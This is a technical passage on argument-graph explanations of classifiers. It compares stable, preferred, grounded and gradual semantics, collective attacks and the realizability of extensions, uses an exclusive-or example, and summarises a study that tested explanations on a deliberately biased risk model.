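*Characteristics of Multiple Viewpoints in Abstract Argumentation* (Dunne, Dvořák and colleagues, 2015) gives a general way to remove unwanted stable extensions. For each wrong row, the method adds an argument that attacks itself and is attacked by every original argument outside the row. For the wrong row {form yes, tax yes, flag}, the new argument x is attacked by itself, "form no", "tax no" and "pass".

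No extension can contain x, so a stable extension has to attack it. The wrong row doesn't, since only arguments outside the row attack x. Every right row does:

| Right row | Members that attack x |
|---|---|
| form no, tax no, pass | all three |
| form no, tax yes, flag | form no |
| form yes, tax no, flag | tax no |
| form yes, tax yes, pass | pass |

Three more arguments remove the other wrong rows in the same way. The finished graph has ten arguments and 22 attacks, and its stable extensions are the four right rows. Its semi-stable extensions are the same four, because stable extensions exist.

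Preferred semantics still returns all eight sets. The added arguments attack only themselves, so each wrong row remains admissible. Letting each added argument also attack the class in its wrong row fixes this. Each wrong row then has an attacker it can't defeat, while every right row defeats all four added arguments. The general construction that Dunne and colleagues give for preferred semantics is much larger and would add 24 arguments to this example.

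The repair doesn't help the applicant much. The argument x doesn't represent a feature value, past case or rule, so a program has nothing to print for it. In the version for stable semantics, x attacks no other argument. Explanations that trace attacks backwards, like those of Borg and Bex, would therefore give the attack from "pass" on "flag" as the reason the application wasn't flagged. They would leave out both records, although the agreement between the records is the whole reason.

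The number of arguments this repair adds also grows quickly. If a classifier flags applications with an odd number of "yes" answers to n questions, there are 2ⁿ wrong rows, so 20 questions require more than a million added arguments. Listing the wrong rows requires knowing the classifier's output for every input, and anyone who knows that could show the applicant the right row instead.

In *On extended conflict-freeness in argumentation*, Caminada and Vesic add arguments that people can read. When three arguments can't all be accepted, they add three more, each with two of the originals as premises and the rejection of the third as its conclusion. For the wrong row above, one of these is "both records list a job, so the application is not flagged", which attacks "flag". Anything that attacks one of the two premises must also attack the added argument, or the graph may gain unwanted extensions.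 They prove that, with these additions, no extension contains a forbidden combination under any semantics that selects admissible sets.

Exclusive-or needs 12 of these arguments, three for each of the four rows it rules out. Only some make good explanations. A poor one is "the application is flagged and the form lists a job, so the tax record does not list one". This is a valid inference about the classifier, but flagging an application has no influence on the tax record.

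### What each semantics can produce

Dunne and colleagues also determine, more generally, which collections of sets can be the full list of extensions of some graph. The graph may have any number of extra arguments, as long as no extension contains them. In the table, two arguments clash if no set in the collection contains both.

| Semantics | Collections it can produce |
|---|---|
| Grounded | exactly one set |
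| Stable | no set contains another, and every argument missing from a set clashes with one of its members; the collection may also be empty |
| Preferred, semi-stable | at least one set, no set contains another, and any two sets have members that clash with each other |

A set of full rows always meets the condition for stable semantics, because any argument missing from a row clashes with a rival value or class in that row. Every classifier on a finite set of inputs therefore has a graph whose stable extensions are its rows. Exclusive-or is difficult because only single values are allowed as arguments, not because of stable semantics.

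However, shorter explanations can fail the test. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least two of three checks, a, b and c. The sufficient reasons for approval are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. No two of the three arguments conflict, so no graph has exactly these sets as its stable, preferred or semi-stable extensions. For {a, b} to be stable, a or b would have to attack c, but an attack from a would rule out {a, c}, and an attack from b would rule out {b, c}.

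Preferred and semi-stable semantics can produce the same collections of extensions, although they may give different extensions for a particular graph. Greater expressive power is therefore not a reason to choose semi-stable over preferred semantics. Both can produce some collections that stable semantics can't, such as the one containing {a, b}, {a, d, e} and {b, c, e}. Stable semantics can't produce it because {a, b} leaves out e, even though e appears with a in one set and with b in another. Dunne and colleagues prove that if a semantics returns only conflict-free sets, and there is always an attack between any two of its extensions, it can't produce any collection that these two can't.

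Grounded semantics gives one extension per graph, so no graph can have both a profile for "flag" and a profile for "pass" as grounded extensions. This matters for feature graphs that summarise a whole table, but not for AA-CBR, which builds a new graph for each input and needs only one answer from it.

A designer can check in polynomial time whether a list of desired profiles meets the conditions before building anything. For these four semantics, if a list meets the conditions, so does every non-empty subset of it.

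### Attacks by sets of arguments

Nielsen and Parsons, in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*, let a set of arguments jointly attack another argument when no member of the set could attack it alone. A set of arguments is then conflict-free if it doesn't contain both a whole attacking set and its target. Attacking one member of the attacking set is enough to defend the target.

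Collective attacks express exclusive-or without added arguments:

- "form yes" and "tax yes" together attack "flag", and so do "form no" and "tax no";
- "form yes" and "tax no" together attack "pass", and so do "form no" and "tax yes".

When the rival values of each record attack each other, the graph has six arguments and eight attacks. The four correct rows are its stable extensions, and also its preferred and semi-stable extensions. The applicant with two listed jobs now gets a sensible explanation, that the application wasn't flagged because both records list a job.

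*On the expressive power of collective attacks* proves that when sets of arguments can attack collectively, stable, preferred and semi-stable semantics can produce any non-empty finite collection of extensions in which no set contains another. In the construction, each desired extension collectively attacks every argument outside it. Attacks by up to k + 1 arguments can express more than attacks by up to k. Grounded semantics still returns one set.

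The three pairs of checks become possible explanations if each pair jointly attacks the third check. But an applicant who passes all three checks is also approved, so a reader who takes the attack for a real conflict would be misled. The attack only limits the explanation to two checks. Collective attacks also don't shorten long rules. With them, the odd-number rule for 20 questions still needs more than a million attacks, each by 20 arguments.

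According to *Expressiveness of SETAFs and Support-Free ADFs under 3-valued Semantics* (2020), ordinary graphs can match collective attacks if one adds extra arguments to the graph and deletes them from the extensions before comparing. Caminada and Vesic's construction needs this deletion because its extensions contain some of the added arguments. The main advantage of collective attacks is therefore that readers don't have to deal with those arguments.

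Abstract dialectical frameworks go further by giving each argument a logical formula that states when to accept it. *Characterizing Realizability in Abstract Argumentation* (2016) proves that collective attacks can express more than ordinary attacks, and that even a restricted kind of dialectical framework, in which every link is an attack or a support, can express more than collective attacks. The formula for "flag" could be the exclusive-or rule, but then the formula is the explanation and the links add little.

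### Degrees of strength

Gradual semantics replace the three statuses with numerical strengths, and Rago and colleagues found graphs of this kind especially prominent in work on neural networks. In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni start each argument i at a base score τ(i) and repeatedly replace its strength s(i) by

max(0, τ(i) + Σⱼ w(j, i) · s(j)),

where w(j, i) is the weight of the link from j to i, negative for an attack and positive for a support. The final strengths are the values on which this process settles, if it settles. Neural networks often use the same calculation for their neurons.

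Degrees of strength alone can't express exclusive-or if the only links run from feature values to classes. Suppose each feature value has strength 1 if it matches the application and 0 otherwise, and a class's strength is its weighted sum, or 0 if that sum is negative. "Pass" must be stronger than "flag" in the two rows where the records agree, and weaker in the two where they differ. Each feature value occurs once in each pair of rows, so a class's weighted sums have the same total over both pairs. A class must have positive sums in the rows it wins, so replacing negative sums by 0 can only raise its total in the rows it loses. The total strength of "pass" is therefore at least as great where the records differ as where they agree, and that of "flag" is no greater. So if "pass" has the greater total where the records agree, it also has the greater total where they differ, which contradicts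 the requirement that it be weaker in both of those rows.

One intermediate argument, "both yes", is enough to solve the problem. It has base score 1, and "form no" and "tax no" each attack it with weight −1. "Flag" has base score 0. "Form yes" and "tax yes" each support it with weight 1, and "both yes" attacks it with weight −2. "Pass" keeps a fixed strength of 0.5.

| Form | Tax record | "Both yes" | "Flag" | "Pass" | Prediction |
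|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | pass |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | flag |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | flag |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | pass |

This intermediate argument has a clear meaning because a person designed it. Gould and Toni point out that reading a trained neural network as an argument graph doesn't turn its hidden neurons into meaningful concepts. Their own classifiers use past cases as arguments. One of their earlier classifiers, Gradual AA-CBR, learns the strengths of cases and links (Gould and Toni, 2025, *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*). It performed about as well as neural networks and much better than earlier versions of AA-CBR.

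In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) apply gradual semantics to a neural network that rates defendants' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. They treat each neuron as an argument and each connection as an attack or a support. Before training the network on 5,278 records, they planted a racial bias by relabelling 70% of the low-risk African-American defendants as medium risk and about 70% of the medium-risk ones as high risk.

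The classifier rated one African-American defendant medium risk, but low risk when only the recorded race was changed. The researchers measured how much a small change in each input would affect the strength of "medium". Race scored −0.0175, the smallest effect of the eight features. For the gap between "medium" and "low", race scored 0.2764, the largest of the eight. This second score is the effect on "medium" minus the effect on "low", so race must have scored about −0.29 for "low". An explanation of "medium" alone therefore missed the bias, which came from race weakening "low".

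In 141 test cases, changing race alone turned a medium rating into a low one. Among the eight features, race had an average rank of 5.16 in the ordinary explanations and 2.62 in the contrastive ones. This is a real improvement, but race still didn't rank first on average, even though these cases were selected because race was decisive. Changing the recorded race and rerunning the network had already exposed the bias without an argument graph.

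The numbers also depend on the formula. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) observe in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that gradual semantics often give divergent or counterintuitive results, even on simple graphs without cycles. In an example from Yin and colleagues, "stripes" and "herbivore" both support "zebra", and every base score is 0.5. DF-QuAD, the semantics they use there, gives "zebra" a strength of 0.875. Quadratic energy semantics, which they use for a medical example, would give it 0.75. Neither number is the probability that the animal is a zebra. Like grounded semantics, a gradual semantics gives one result per graph, so it can't give alternative profiles.

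### Are the extensions only maximal consistent subsets?

A long-standing objection is that argumentation can be a complicated way to get a simple answer. In the 1990s, Claudette Cayrol showed that, for one natural way of defining attacks between logical arguments, the stable extensions correspond exactly to the maximal consistent subsets of the premises. These are the subsets that don't contradict themselves but would if any other premise were added. Leila Amgoud and Philippe Besnard later reached similar conclusions for a broad class of logic-based systems. If the results are always the same, one could list the subsets without building an argument graph.

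Caminada and Vesic illustrate the correspondence with the premises x, y and "not both x and y". The graph has three preferred extensions, all of them stable, and each contains the arguments for two of the three premises. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove a similar result for contradictory databases. If no fact has priority over another, the stable extensions are the maximal consistent subsets of the facts, and the grounded extension is the intersection of those subsets.

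For feature graphs, the objection is strongest when the graph is accurate. Half of the extensions of the first graph for exclusive-or contradict the classifier, so they aren't maximal consistent subsets. With collective attacks, the extensions are exactly the maximal sets of values and classes that are consistent with the classifier, but these are just the rows of the original table. The same objection applies to sufficient reasons, because all attacks between them are mutual.

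One reply is that attacks can be one-way. In the original loan file, the maximal conflict-free sets are {a, d}, {b, d} and {c}, where c is the argument from the missing credit record. Stable semantics drops {c} because the arguments from income and debts attack c, and c doesn't attack them back. A critic could respond that priorities between premises have the same effect without arguments. Bienvenu and Bourgaux's main result supports this response. They show that, with priorities, the stable extensions are exactly the maximal consistent subsets that one can't improve by adding a fact that outranks everything removed to make room for it.

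In their work, argumentation also contributes a new, cautious way of answering queries, defined using the grounded extension. This method accepts only facts that belong to all of these optimal subsets, and it avoids the much harder task of finding every fact the subsets share.

Another reply is that two methods can return the same set but explain it differently, since only the attacks show which argument defends which. This difference matters little when every attack is mutual, because an argument is then always rejected for conflicting with an accepted one, which a list of incompatible pairs would also show. It matters more in AA-CBR, where a past case may be relevant only because it defeats an exception to the default.
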